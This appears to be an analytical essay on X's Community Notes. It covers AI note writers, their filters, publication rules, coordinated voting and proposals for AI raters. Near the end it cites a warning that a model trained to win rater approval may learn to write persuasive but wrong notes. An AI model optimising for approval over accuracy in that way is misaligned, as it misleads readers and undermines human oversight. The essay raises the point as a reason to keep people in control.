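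Skipping these posts is reasonable if the only aim is to save ratings. The fifty unpublished notes used volunteers' time without giving readers a correction, and a fifty-first would probably have failed too. Skipping does harm when the prediction is wrong and a better-worded or better-sourced note could have won agreement. This matters because so many political falsehoods go uncorrected. According to The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026), NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sources, found that Community Notes failed to flag 93.1% of false claims about the midterms. Even without any filtering, disagreement among raters could account for much of that figure.

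The Notable Post Model is designed to skip little-seen posts because a note usually needs at least ten ratings to be published. It dropped 83% of the posts in the largest feed, but those posts had only 28% of the views, so a kept post had about twelve times as many views on average as a dropped one. The best argument for the filter is that notes on most of the dropped posts would reach few people even if they collected enough ratings. But a scam aimed at a small community can do damage without a large audience.

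The number of people who will see a new post is also hard to predict. A tenth of posts enter the largest feed within nine minutes of publication, before anyone knows how far they will spread. If the Community Writer first processes a post within 45 minutes of its publication, it can try again 45 minutes later. In June, 182,143 posts went through this second check. The model kept 14,253 of them, the Community Writer submitted notes on 1,117, and X published notes on 58.

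Other posts are hard for machines to judge. While building her own AI writer, DiResta found that state and local government websites often block automated access. If an election official explains an incident on Facebook, a person can read the explanation, but a bot may be unable to retrieve it and have to wait for a journalist to report the same facts. The Screenshot Rejector's standard is also hard to meet for AI-generated images, since there may be no original photograph to find. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* found that its machine-written notes got better ratings than human-written ones on most subjects, but had little or no advantage on posts about AI-generated content. Miller and colleagues acknowledge that people often do better on subjects that move fast or need more nuance. For 30% of the posts with a published note in June, no AI writer had proposed one.

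The filters could also reinforce their own mistakes. If the Community Writer skips a post and nobody else corrects it, the post enters the training data as one where no note was published. Similarly, the Recent Context Rejector's examples of failure include notes that another model deleted, so a mistaken deletion could make it more likely to reject similar notes later.

X could test for these problems by taking a random 1% of the posts that the first filter drops from the largest feed and sending them through the rest of the process. In June that would have been about 5,700 posts. If the later stages had passed them at the usual rate, raters would have received about 440 extra notes over four weeks, compared with roughly 98,000 from all writers. The publication rate of those notes would show how many corrections the first filter was blocking.

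### Deleting notes after as few as three ratings

Filtering continues after a note reaches volunteers. Every 60 seconds, the Community Writer checks the ratings on its notes and deletes those it predicts will fail. It uses a logistic regression, which estimates a probability from a weighted sum of inputs. The inputs are the numbers of Helpful, Somewhat Helpful and Not Helpful ratings, along with the reasons raters selected. The model counts these separately for raters at the two ends and in the middle of X's viewpoint line.

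X trained the model on snapshots of past notes as they collected their first 30 ratings. The model can delete a note with three or four ratings if it predicts with high confidence that the note will fail, and it uses a lower confidence threshold from five ratings onward. X generally needs at least five ratings to reject a note, so the Community Writer can withdraw one before raters can reject it.

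Deleting a note removes it from volunteers' screens and spares them from rating it. It also protects the Community Writer's quota, because a deleted note lowers the hit rate less than a rejected one.

The cost is that a deleted note can never recover, whereas the status of any other note can change for two weeks. Suppose the flood note's first three ratings are all Not Helpful. In the earlier example, each of those subtracted 0.2 of support and each Helpful rating added 0.8. The scoring formula would then require 14 Helpful ratings in a row to bring the note to 0.40:

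$$\frac{3(-0.2) + 14(0.8)}{17 + 8.97} = 0.41$$

A note with a bad start would need fourteen favourable ratings to reach the threshold, compared with nine for a note without one. Fourteen is high but achievable, given that published notes have a median of 57 ratings.

Suppose 85% of all raters would approve of a good note. If its first three raters are typical and rate independently, the chance that all three disapprove is about 1 in 300. But the first people to see a post may be its author's followers, and if only half of them would approve of the note, the chance rises to 1 in 8. The model counts ratings separately by viewpoint, which should help because three bad ratings from one side are weaker evidence against the note than three from across the spectrum.

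Most notes also have less than two weeks to recover in practice. Laprevotte examined older notes that had enough support per rating but too few ratings to pass. After the first three days, 68.8% of them received no further ratings from established raters. Waiting a day or two before deleting a note would therefore preserve much of its chance of recovery, though it would use more ratings.

Miller and colleagues found that the model's predictions improve as ratings accumulate, but don't report how many deleted notes would otherwise have been published. X could measure this by keeping a random tenth of the notes marked for deletion.

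### X's control of the filters

These choices matter more because X itself runs the dominant AI writers. X's role became clear only in the autumn, when its engineers published their paper and code and Jay Baxter, who leads engineering for Community Notes, discussed the project on X. DiResta and her co-authors then reported that in September, six accounts powered by the Community Writer wrote more than 90% of AI-written notes and 55% of all published notes.

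X responds that its Community Writer has no special access. Miller and colleagues state that it runs separately from X's internal infrastructure, gets posts and submits notes through the public interface, and must meet the same entry requirements and quotas as any other AI writer. Human raters still decide which notes are published. X's filters also apply only to its own drafts, so anyone else may write a note on a post that the Community Writer skips.

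Even under equal rules, X has far more resources than outside developers. X can use its own models and data for free, while an outside developer has to pay for Grok or for access to posts on X. Few volunteers could afford to generate 240,000 drafts in a month and discard five sixths of them. X's terms also bar developers from training a foundation model on its content, which would apparently stop an outsider from building an equivalent of CN Grok in the same way. Only writers that meet the 90-day standard X sets for its largest feed can get the real-time ratings needed for early deletion.

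These advantages help X submit more notes and submit them sooner, which gives the notes more time to collect ratings. When the Community Writer and another AI writer both propose a note on the same post, the Community Writer's comes first 95% of the time, excluding notes that are later deleted.

X has therefore kept more control than the rating system alone suggests. Its staff can't overrule the raters, but they set the thresholds that determine which posts the largest writer tries to correct. X's owner, Elon Musk, promoted some of the false election claims in NewsGuard's study, so independent checks on those thresholds are particularly important. The published code helps, but outsiders would also need a record of skipped posts to see how the filters work in practice.

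### How independent writers screen their notes

X does not make other AI writers filter as heavily. Its entry test covers a writer's 50 most recent practice notes:

- at least 95% must have working links
- at least 98% must pass an automated check for harassment and abuse
- at least 30% must score above the bottom fifth of published notes on ClaimOpinion
- no more than 30% may score below the bottom twentieth of published notes

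The ClaimOpinion requirements are lenient. In a typical batch of published notes, about 80% would score above the bottom fifth, but X requires only 30% to do so. Of the 65 accounts that began the test, only five failed on ClaimOpinion. Thirteen never submitted enough practice notes, and another fifteen passed but never submitted a note to raters. After the test, the quota gives operators a reason to screen their notes, but they can choose how.

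In *World's First AI Community Note*, Nathan Young says he added stricter filters because his bot was producing too many mediocre notes. The bot first checks that the linked page exists and supports the note. It then rejects the draft if the original post was rhetorical or sarcastic, or if the correction is too minor. Another filter favours notes that say what did happen over those that deny something happened. Young added it because the bot tended to declare events false after only a brief search. To correct a rumour that Donald Trump had died, for example, he wanted the note to cite a report that Trump had been seen playing golf.

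Satire is a persistent problem. The AI writer in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* dropped 29.0% of posts because readers were unlikely to find them misleading, and another 6.9% for lack of evidence. Even so, when raters didn't fully approve its notes, they marked them "not needed" more often than human-written notes on the same posts (36.6% versus 25.7%). The writer had often taken a joke or an opinion literally. Its screening was much lighter than the Community Writer's, and X published a higher share of its notes (13.1%), but it worked in an earlier period and on posts that enough users had already flagged.

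DiResta's bot uses several models to select posts, draft notes and check one another's work, and she approves every note herself before it goes to raters. Human effort therefore again limits how many notes can be submitted, as it does when people write them. This approach may suit a specialised bot that covers election rumours, but she would have had to review about 1,430 notes a day to match the Community Writer's output in June.

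In *Watching a bot attempt to fact-check*, Mahadevan describes a filter based on evidence instead of likely approval. His bot covers only American politics and searches for a fact-check or primary source that directly addresses the post's claim. If it finds only something related, it writes nothing. Mahadevan expects a low helpfulness rating because he deliberately chose a subject on which raters often disagree. If few of the bot's notes win approval, X's quota could limit it to five notes a day, even if all of them are accurate.

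## The case for publishing notes on fewer ratings

Quotas and filters reduce the number of notes competing for volunteers' ratings. A third position is that X should leave that number alone and change its publication rule, which holds back notes that raters already like. If X could decide on fewer ratings, the same amount of volunteer work would get more corrections published.

X's scoring formula treats every note as if it had about nine extra ratings of zero support, so a note with strong support can still go unpublished because it has too few ratings. To estimate how often this happens, Laprevotte examined 529,847 waiting notes that passed every main test in his rebuilt version of Core except the helpfulness threshold of 0.40. For 178,783 of them (33.7%), average support was already high enough that more ratings of the same kind would eventually have led to publication.

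If 87% of X's roughly 3 million notes are waiting, these notes make up only about 7% of the backlog. But X has published so few notes that releasing all of these would increase the total by more than half.

Waiting longer doesn't solve the problem. Of the 152,749 notes in this group that were at least 180 days old, 44.3% received no further ratings from established raters after their first day. X could try to find more raters for these notes, and R Street has projected what effect that might have. Laprevotte would rather make better use of the ratings these notes already have.

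### A rule based on precedent

Laprevotte's rule compares a waiting note with notes X has already published. The rule publishes the waiting note if its ratings are at least as strong as those that were enough to publish several earlier notes.

The first step is to work out how generous each rater usually is. A rating above that person's usual level counts as support, and one below it as opposition. A Helpful rating from someone who rarely gives one therefore counts for more, though Laprevotte caps the weight of any single rating.

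The rule then splits the raters by their side of X's viewpoint line and measures four things on each side: total support, total opposition, the number of ratings, and the number of ratings from people far from the centre. People at the far ends often object most strongly, so the last measure shows whether they have had a chance to object.

Suppose the flood note and an earlier published note have these figures:

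| Measure (negative side / positive side) | Flood note | Earlier published note |
|---|---|---|
| Support | 4.1 / 3.2 | 3.8 / 2.5 |
| Opposition | 0.3 / 0.4 | 0.5 / 0.9 |
| Ratings | 9 / 8 | 8 / 6 |
| Ratings from people far from the centre | 3 / 2 | 2 / 2 |

The flood note matches or beats the earlier note on all eight measures. To publish it, the rule requires four things:

1. The note must match or beat at least five published notes in this way.
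2. No rejected note may match or beat it on all eight measures. If one does, raters have already turned down a note with evidence at least as good.
3. Its total support must be at least 3.0, which takes about eight typical ratings.
4. It must still meet the first three conditions after the rule adds one imaginary hostile rating, of the maximum weight, to either side.

The last condition is the hardest to meet. If the maximum weight is 0.6, a hostile rating on the negative side raises the flood note's opposition there from 0.3 to 0.9. The flood note then no longer beats the earlier note, which had 0.5, so it needs five other precedents that it would still beat after such a rating. In Laprevotte's test, this condition eliminated 53.3% of the notes that reached it.

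Because the rule uses totals instead of an average, a favourable rating can never count against a note, although it sometimes does under X's formula. The comparison covers only the ratings, so a note about a flood can qualify based on five earlier notes about football transfers.

### What the rule would have published

Laprevotte used the notes written before 10 November 2025 as precedents and replayed the ratings on the 857,256 notes that followed, up to 30 August 2026. The rule published 69,074 of the notes that X published, or 75.4%. The two systems disagreed on the rest:

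| | Published only by X | Published only by the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Notes | 22,596 | 35,945 |
| Median number of ratings | 43 | 50 |
| Median share of ratings marked Not Helpful | 15.0% | 6.4% |
| Approval among randomly sampled raters | 86.5% | 85.8% |

He proposes running the rule alongside X's scorers, so that a note needs to pass only one of them. X would then have published 39.2% more notes.

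The notes had a median of 50 ratings, which is surprisingly high for notes that supposedly had too few. At 50 ratings, X's formula requires average support of 0.47, only slightly more than the 0.40 it would require with unlimited ratings. A shortage of ratings can therefore explain only part of why X didn't publish these notes, and Core had firmly rejected 12,898 of them. The rule publishes some notes with few ratings, but it also overturns some of X's judgements about how much support is enough.

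The gain in speed is modest. After allowing for X's processing time and the delay before it shows a note, Laprevotte found that the rule published shared notes a median of 0.9 hours earlier. The mean gain was 9.3 hours, because X publishes some notes very late. In *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes*, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025) found that half of the notes published in early 2025 passed within 4 hours 47 minutes of submission, and half within 15 hours 17 minutes of the original post. Much of the delay came before anyone had written the note, so a faster publication rule can't shorten that part, though a faster writer can.

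To compare quality, Laprevotte used X's randomly sampled ratings, which he kept out of the rule's evidence. For each note with at least three such ratings, he calculated the Helpful share of all Helpful and Not Helpful ratings. The notes the rule added scored about the same as the notes only X published, but the latter are X's more contested notes. All the notes X published scored 90.8%.

The grades also cover a small share of the added notes. When Laprevotte compared his rule with a looser version of another scorer, only 635 of the 11,498 notes unique to his rule had enough random ratings to grade. The other 94.5% could be better or worse than the graded notes.

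Many of the added notes look weaker once more ratings arrive. Applying the rule only once X locks a note's status, after two weeks, adds 22,351 notes instead of 35,945. These score 91.0%, level with X's own notes. X could publish early and keep rechecking, but about 13,600 of the added notes would later disappear, as many of X's own notes already do.

Even the smaller number would be a substantial gain. X would publish 24% more notes from the same ratings, or use about 20% fewer ratings per published note. Some of the saving might not last, because X ties AI writers' quotas to their success. If a writer's hit rate rose by the same proportion, from 12% to about 15%, its quota would rise from 110 notes a day to almost 200. The replay can't account for these larger quotas or for the extra ratings a note attracts once everyone can see it.

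### Protection against luck and organized voting

The defence of X's phantom ratings is that they guard against lucky early support and organized voting. The system's designers also preferred missing some good notes to showing bad ones, according to a passage from their original paper quoted in *Community Notes by X*.

The risk of a note passing by luck is easy to underestimate. Suppose only half of all potential raters would mark the flood note Helpful. If X's model expects 0.2 from each of them, as before, the note's long-run average support is 0.30, and X should not publish it. Without the phantom ratings, the note would still reach the 0.40 threshold half the time after five ratings and a quarter of the time after twenty. With them, it can't pass on five ratings and has about a 0.6% chance on twenty. X recalculates scores every hour, so without the phantom ratings a mediocre note would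 get many chances to pass during a lucky run.

The same reasoning applies to the 178,783 notes that seemed to need only more ratings. Some had high averages by luck, and more ratings would have lowered those averages.

Organized voting is the other danger. Laprevotte simulated it by adding one rating from each of several established accounts. The table gives the share of 10,000 waiting notes that the accounts could get published, and of 10,000 published notes that they could take down:

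| Coordinated accounts | Published: Core alone | Published: with the rule | Taken down: Core alone | Taken down: with the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% | 2.7% | 24.4% | 5.6% |
| 5 | 4.0% | 17.7% | 66.4% | 52.5% |
| 10 | 18.3% | 48.0% | 82.9% | 78.7% |
| 20 | 66.5% | 69.3% | 92.6% | 91.8% |

Adding the rule makes it much easier for five or ten accounts to force a note to be published. Against twenty accounts, X's present formula offers little more protection than the rule does. These figures include both good and bad notes, so some of the forced notes would have deserved publication.

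Laprevotte also tested a stricter version, in which a note must still qualify after losing one favourable rating. This reduces the success rate of five accounts from 17.7% to 11.9%, but it also reduces the additions to 19,927 and the median time saved to about ten minutes. Most of the speed comes from deciding on little evidence, which also makes the rule easier to manipulate.

The other half of the table shows a weakness in X's formula, which is that a single hostile account can take down about a quarter of published notes, presumably because many pass by a narrow margin. In *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025) studied this kind of attack at a larger scale by running X's published code on simulated data with 20,000 notes, 10,750 raters and about 1.8 million ratings. When around 20% of raters voted down helpful notes from one side,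 X's algorithm published none of those notes and treated the other side's notes normally. When raters were polarized and chose notes selectively, as few as 5% of them could suppress nine tenths of the notes they targeted.

Truong and colleagues did not simulate groups trying to get bad notes published, so their results don't support the phantom ratings and, if anything, support a change. Even with honest raters, the algorithm failed to publish at least 30% of the helpful notes in the simulations with a realistic number of ratings, but only 1.3% in a smaller test where every rater rated every note. The two set-ups differed in other ways too, but the gap suggests that the system misses many good notes because ratings are sparse.

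People also try to vote notes down on the real platform. CJR's *Get Noted* (2025) reports that Shadow of Ezra, a Telegram channel with more than 160,000 subscribers, asked its subscribers to rate a note on one of its own X posts as unhelpful. The note, which corrected a claim that Jacqueline Kennedy used "vitamin B" as a code for methamphetamine, lost its published status about a day later. CJR found at least twenty similar appeals by this channel and one other, though it could not show how many subscribers had followed them.

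### How X has lowered the bar

X has already begun to publish some notes on fewer ratings. *The Trust-Consensus Paradox* (de la Fuente, Doctor and Hohlfeld, 2025) reports that X announced the Gaussian scorer as a pilot in November 2025, after criticism that notes appeared too slowly. X said the scorer could surface many more helpful notes, and at first showed them only to a random test group.

In a separate experiment, X has shown previews of notes to a limited group of users in the United States. These notes have strongly positive ratings from people with different perspectives but are still collecting more. A preview is a sensible compromise, because a mistake reaches fewer people and X can withdraw the note before publishing it widely.

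X has also announced a safeguard against organized voting. It compares a promising note's score with the score from randomly chosen raters to find cases where the random raters are much less favourable. An organized group can send its members to a particular note, but it can't choose whom X samples. However, most notes get so few random ratings that the check will often have little data.

How X lowers the bar considerably affects note quality. Laprevotte tried three simpler changes, each set to add about as many notes as his own rule. Reducing Core's penalty, which removes most of the phantom ratings, did worst. The notes that only this change added scored 10.6 percentage points below those that only his rule added. Lowering Core's threshold from 0.40 to 0.31 did better, with a gap of 3.4 points.

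The third change was to lower the threshold of the Gaussian scorer, which he also had to rebuild. The notes that only this scorer added scored 2.1 points higher than those unique to his rule. X may therefore be able to get much of the benefit by loosening a model it already runs. The replay may exaggerate what X is missing, since X's newest models had had little time to act on the latest notes.

### Notes stalled by disagreement

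Many waiting notes have enough ratings but too little agreement, so lowering the minimum number of ratings would not get them published. Suppose equal numbers of people from the two ends of the viewpoint line rate a note, and 90% of one side mark it Helpful but only 20% of the other do. Overall approval is 55%, which gives average support of 0.35 on the assumptions used for the flood note. Even with ten thousand ratings in the same proportions, average support would stay below 0.40.

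If 40% of the second side approved, average support would be 0.45, and the note would pass with 72 ratings. At 30% or less, it could never pass. The algorithm cannot determine whether the second side dislikes a note because it is slanted or because it is true. IDZ (2025), a German research institute commenting on Meta's version of the system, calls this a filter for "polarizing yet factually accurate content".

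Bouchaud and Ramaciotti measured the effect on X. They examined 1.9 million notes and found that, around four elections, raters approved notes about the election less often than notes in general:

| Election | Election notes published | All notes published in the same period |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | 6.9% | 14.7% |
| United Kingdom, 2024 | 8.2% | 10.9% |
| France, 2024 | 12.8% | 16.8% |
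| Germany, 2025 | 8.6% | 11.9% |

By contrast, X published 39% of notes about scams, fraud and impersonation. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) found the same pattern in the wording of notes. Words such as "giveaway" and "airdrop" were typical of published notes near the centre of the viewpoint line, while French and Serbian political terms were typical of those far from it.

A lack of volunteers probably doesn't explain the low rate on elections. In Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's data, political posts made up 65.2% of the posts with proposed notes but received 76.6% of the ratings. They received about 75% more ratings per post than posts on other subjects.

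Extra ratings can achieve little in a case like the false rumour about Spencer Pratt's votes in Los Angeles. An Associated Press spokesperson told PolitiFact that the AP's automatic count had added votes for one group of candidates a minute before it added votes for the group that included Pratt. Across the two updates he received 21,870 votes, more than either of his main rivals. The county's results were public, and a federal prosecutor appointed by the Trump administration also called the claim false.

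DiResta found 60 notes on 29 posts that repeated the rumour. The posts had about 25 million views in total. Fifty-one of the notes were accurate, and AI systems had written 13. X published none of the 60. She reports that the notes had received plenty of ratings, and NoteTracker, a university tool that separates neglected notes from contested ones, classified almost all of them as lacking consensus.

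Laprevotte's rule would probably not have published these notes. It limits how much opposition a note may have from each side, and in the replay it was stricter than X about contested notes. The notes that only X published had more than twice the share of Not Helpful ratings.

It is harder to say how many election falsehoods go uncorrected for this reason. NewsGuard's count of uncorrected midterm claims doesn't settle the matter, because The Straits Times did not report whether anyone had proposed notes on those posts. An earlier count by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, is more informative. It found that 209 of 283 misleading election posts had an accurate note that X had not shown to all users, according to Ortutay (2024), in an Associated Press report carried by Fortune. Those notes had already been written, and some may have had too few ratings to be shown.

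X could publish more of these notes by requiring less agreement across viewpoints, but that would weaken what makes notes acceptable to both sides. *Birdwatch* (2022), which introduced the bridging algorithm, used surveys to compare it with a scoring method that did not account for such agreement. People with different political affiliations found the notes chosen by the bridging algorithm more helpful.

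The requirement may also influence what people write. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026) compared the periods before and after March 2022, when the bridging algorithm replaced majority voting. Notes and contributors became less divided by viewpoint, while the average helpfulness of notes stayed about the same. This comparison can't prove that the algorithm caused the change, but if it did, publishing notes with one-sided support would give writers less reason to choose words and sources that their opponents might accept.

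## The case for more raters, human or machine

X could collect more ratings instead of loosening its publication rule to get more out of the ones it has. R Street makes the fullest case for this, calling rater attention the "binding constraint" on Community Notes. It proposes using rewards to bring back inactive volunteers and adding AI raters alongside them. It estimates that, with enough ratings, X could publish about twice as many AI-written notes.

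### R Street's projection

Between September 2025 and March 2026, AI accounts wrote 31,464 notes. X published 5,673 of them (18.0%) and rejected 718, while 22,499 were waiting. R Street set aside the waiting notes flagged in X's public data for one-sided support. It treated the other 7,040 as good candidates that only lacked ratings.

To estimate how many under-rated notes would pass, R Street used the *verdict success rate*, its term for published notes divided by published plus rejected notes. The rate was 88.8% for AI-written notes and 68.5% for human-written ones. R Street applied each AI writer's rate to that writer's under-rated notes. The most prolific account had a rate of 93.5% and 1,271 under-rated notes, so R Street expected 1,188 of them to pass. Across all AI writers, the projection came to 6,193 more published notes and a publication rate of 37.7%. R Street calls this projection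 conservative.

The verdict success rate greatly overstates how often notes succeed, because it leaves out notes still waiting for a verdict, and most unsuccessful notes end up waiting. A note that divides raters gets no verdict, however many people rate it, so it never counts as a failure.

Of the 22,499 waiting notes, 7,040 had too few ratings, and X was holding back the other 15,459 because of the flag. Including the published and rejected notes, raters had therefore assessed 21,850 AI-written notes, and X had published 26.0% of them. If the notes with too few ratings did as well, X would publish about 1,830 of them.

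Some of the flagged notes might pass too. R Street says in one place that more ratings could not get them published, and in another that raters from the other side still might. Each 1% of the flagged notes that passed would add about 155 published notes. The 26% figure is also a forecast of how these notes would fare under X's present rule, which may hold back some accurate notes.

### What happens to notes with plenty of ratings

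The field test in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* provides a separate check, because it reports how often notes succeeded once they had a given number of ratings:

| Minimum ratings | AI-written notes published | Human-written notes published |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18.7% | 20.9% |
| 30 | 27.9% | 27.0% |
| 50 | 29.4% | 28.8% |

X published 211 of this AI writer's notes and rejected about 18, a success rate of 92% among notes that reached a verdict. R Street's method would therefore predict that more than 90% of the writer's notes with too few ratings would pass if enough people rated them. But even among the writer's notes with at least 50 ratings, fewer than 30% passed.

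The publication rate barely rises between 30 and 50 ratings, so a shortage of ratings can't explain most of the failures at that level. A shortage matters much more below 30. Of the 447 AI-written notes with 10 to 29 ratings, X published only 21, or 4.7%. But some of that difference arises because publication attracts ratings. A note that passes with 20 ratings may soon have 60, which moves it from the lower group to the higher one. The 29.4% may therefore overstate the chances of an ordinary note that receives 50 ratings.

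Applying the rates in the table to R Street's 7,040 notes would give between 1,320 and 2,070 more published notes. Laprevotte found that a third of the waiting notes he studied had enough average support. That rate would give about 2,370 more, but he had already excluded notes that failed X's other main tests.

All these estimates assume that under-rated notes are as good as the rest, but members may have skipped some because they were weak. If a third of the 7,040 were too weak to pass and 26% of the others passed, the total would be about 1,220 notes.

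A reasonable estimate is therefore between 1,000 and 2,000 more published notes over the seven months. That would increase the number of published AI-written notes by 18% to 35%, compared with 109% in R Street's projection. Some of the gain would have come without new raters, because notes written in the two weeks before R Street downloaded its data on 23 March could still change status.

Bringing all 7,040 of these notes up to 50 ratings each would take at most 352,000 ratings, about 1% of the 35.5 million in R Street's data. For AI-written notes, the total supply of ratings therefore matters less than which notes receive them.

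The backlog of human-written notes is much larger, at 312,137. If 54% of them had fewer than ten ratings, as waiting notes did in June, about 168,500 needed more ratings. In June, X published 10.4% of human-written notes that had a verdict or at least ten ratings. At that rate, rating the remaining notes would lead to about 17,500 more being published, again assuming that unrated notes are as good as rated ones. But giving each of them 50 ratings would take about 8.4 million ratings, nearly a quarter of all that volunteers gave. R Street based its projection on AI-written notes, but its argument for more capacity is stronger for human-written ones.

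### Bringing volunteers back

X has little trouble getting people to try rating, but about 800,000 of those enrolled are inactive in any given month. R Street describes this as a problem of keeping volunteers rather than recruiting them.

The main reward at present is the right to write notes, which members earn by rating. That does nothing for someone who has no wish to write. R Street proposes three levels of reward:

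- **Recognition:** badges for accuracy, anonymous leaderboards and public thanks.
- **Access:** detailed statistics on a member's own ratings, and early use of new features.
- **Material rewards:** free X Premium subscriptions, priority in revenue-sharing schemes, or more visibility for the member's posts.

These ideas come from other platforms. Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, gives users more powers as others approve their contributions, and Reddit began offering moderators money and premium features in 2023. Neither example shows how many lapsed Community Notes members would return or how long they would stay.

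Returning members would probably rate fewer than the average of nine notes a month, because a very active minority pushes that average up. The other four fifths of active raters give only about two ratings each. If X brought back 80,000 people and they behaved like the less active majority, they would add about 180,000 ratings a month, an increase of 3%. That would be enough to give 3,600 notes 50 ratings each, provided the new ratings went to notes that needed them.

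Miller and colleagues suggest a simpler incentive. They argue that people find it satisfying when a note they rated is published, so choosing better notes to show raters may also keep volunteers active. This is plausible and wouldn't require X to pay anyone, but they don't report any effect on retention.

### The trouble with rewarding accuracy

R Street wants the rewards to depend on accuracy rather than the number of ratings, because rewarding volume would encourage people to click without reading. But X measures accuracy only by agreement with a note's final status, and a careless rater can score well by that measure.

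In R Street's data, X published 40,791 notes and rejected 16,848. A rater who marked every note Helpful without reading any would have matched about 71% of these verdicts, and 89% of those on AI-written notes. Notes still waiting for a verdict would not count against this rater. Truong and colleagues report that X excludes raters whose answers consistently conflict with the outcomes. This rater might not be excluded.

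Such ratings can even stop a good note from being published. Suppose 20 people rate the flood note and their average support is 0.6, which gives it a passing score of 0.41. Five more members then mark it Helpful, but they mark everything Helpful, so X's model expected those answers and counts them as almost no support. They still increase the number of ratings over which the formula averages:

$$\frac{20 \times 0.6 + 5 \times 0}{25 + 8.97} = 0.35$$

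The note now fails, although all five new ratings were favourable.

A more careful rater might try to guess the outcome. In *Auditing the Auditors*, Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran X's published code on each week's ratings to track people's positions on the viewpoint line. After September 2022, when X began scoring raters on their agreement with final results, the share of raters on the smaller side fell from 41.6% to 36.2%, and those who remained there moved closer to the centre on average.

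New members could have caused some of that shift, so the study also followed 1,202 people who rated notes both before and after the change. Among them, the correlation between a rating and how well the note matched the rater's viewpoint fell from 0.79 to 0.53, meaning that their ratings followed the model's predictions less closely.

That could mean they had become fairer, but Alimohammadi and colleagues interpret it as people conforming to the likely result. They also found that controversial topics received relatively fewer notes after the change. This evidence is only suggestive, because the programme's relaunch in November 2022 probably also changed the notes and people's reasons for rating them.

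If the interpretation is right, stronger rewards for accuracy could undermine the bridging algorithm. In the earlier example, a note with support from 90% of one side but only 20% of the other could never pass. Now suppose a quarter of the people on the second side who dislike the note mark it Helpful anyway, because they expect it to pass. Approval on that side rises to 40%, which is enough for X to publish the note, because the algorithm counts their guesses as agreement across viewpoints.

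Alimohammadi and colleagues propose giving more weight to people whose ratings are consistent. Their method first estimates each person's expected rating of each note, taking into account the person's viewpoint and leniency. It then measures how much the person's actual ratings vary around those estimates. Someone who often disagrees with the majority can keep full influence if they do so consistently. The method predicted unseen ratings better than X's algorithm. It might still need a separate check for people who give every note the same rating, since their ratings are also very consistent.

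Material rewards, such as a free subscription, also give people a reason to open extra accounts. Li and colleagues recommend using privacy-protecting methods to verify that each rater is a distinct person, and limiting the influence of any one account. X would need those protections before it offered anything of value. Badges and personal statistics are safer to try, especially if X bases them on something other than agreement with the verdict.

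### Machines as raters

R Street also proposes AI raters. Developers would train several models on past human ratings, with each model representing a different part of the political spectrum. The models' early assessments would help X decide which notes to show people first. The models' ratings would count for less than human ones, be labeled in the public data and be checked regularly for bias.

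*Supernotes* (2024) describes a system that combines existing notes on a post into a better one, using a simulated jury to choose between drafts. The system picks real raters at random from X's data and predicts how each would rate a draft, based on the text and the rater's profile. It then combines these predictions the way X's algorithm combines real ratings.

The designers could not take each juror's most likely answer as that juror's rating. If each of 100 people has a 60% chance of marking a note Helpful, that method produces 100 Helpful ratings when the real number would be about 60. *Supernotes* reports that this inflated the scores and made them match real ratings less closely. About 60% of all ratings on X are Helpful, so the error would affect many notes.

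Giving a general-purpose model a political identity is easier than training it on individual histories, but it may not reproduce the disagreements that X's algorithm relies on. In *Assessing the Potential of Generative Agents in Crowdsourced Fact-Checking* (2025), AI agents with assigned ages, ethnicities and party affiliations judged the truth of statements more accurately than human crowds. However, their answers hardly varied with those identities, unlike people's.

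That is an advantage for ordinary fact-checking, but such agents would be misleading stand-ins for X's raters. Simulated Republicans and Democrats might agree that Spencer Pratt had received votes in Los Angeles, and a note saying so would pass easily. The note would be correct, but its publication would no longer show that real people from both sides had accepted it.

Lower weights wouldn't keep people in control either, because machines can supply as many ratings as X allows. Suppose six people have marked the flood note Helpful, each adding 0.8 of support. Its score is 0.32. Then 20 AI raters agree with them, and X gives each machine rating a fifth of the normal weight:

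$$\frac{6 \times 0.8 + 20 \times 0.2 \times 0.8}{6 + 20 \times 0.2 + 8.97} = 0.42$$

The AI ratings have caused X to publish a note that only six people rated. If X limited the AI raters' combined weight to that of two people, the score would be 0.38 and the note would remain unpublished. X would therefore need to limit the total influence of AI raters, particularly if many of them run on the same model and make the same mistakes.

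Using AI only to sort the queue is less risky, because a bad prediction can't publish a note. But a note that the model keeps at the bottom may not collect ten ratings before the deadline. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) suggests a useful way to divide the work. An AI evaluates every item, people evaluate a sample, and more of the human effort goes to the kinds of item on which AI ratings are less predictable. Kim designed the method for studies that evaluate AI systems, where the aim is a reliable overall result. Community Notes has to decide on each note separately, so an AI rater that is right on average could still be wrong about many notes.

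The Community Writer's Helpfulness Rejector already predicts raters' decisions, yet in June X published only about 9% of the notes that passed this and the writer's other checks. Many of the unpublished notes lacked ratings, so they were not all mistakes. Even so, passing these filters is far from enough to justify publishing a note.

*GitSearch* (2026), which describes an AI system for writing notes, also compared helpfulness judgements from GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, with those of people on 300 notes. It treated the agreement as good enough to use the model for diagnosing problems, but based its main conclusions on human evaluations.

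X could test AI raters without letting them affect any note. It would record their predictions when a note had, say, five human ratings, and compare them with the final result two weeks later. X should report the results for divisive notes separately, since a model could score well overall by getting the easy ones right.

### The principle that people decide

X's team wants humans to decide which notes are published, even when AI writes them. Li and colleagues, whose paper set out that division of labour, argue that trust in Community Notes depends on who evaluates the notes, regardless of who drafts them. If machines did both jobs, the system could become another form of top-down fact-checking, which many people already distrust. The argument is stronger because X dominates AI note writing. If its Grok models also rated notes, X would have much more control over what appeared under posts.

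Human ratings also provide a check that AI writers can't easily provide themselves. Li and colleagues warn that a model trained to win approval may learn to write persuasive notes that are wrong. An AI rater trained on the same past approvals could share this weakness and reward the wording the AI writer had learned to use.

They do accept simulated raters for training, and propose a model that predicts how different kinds of people would rate a draft, so that AI writers can learn from the predictions. This requires a continuing supply of real ratings, because otherwise the models would increasingly be trained on their own predictions.

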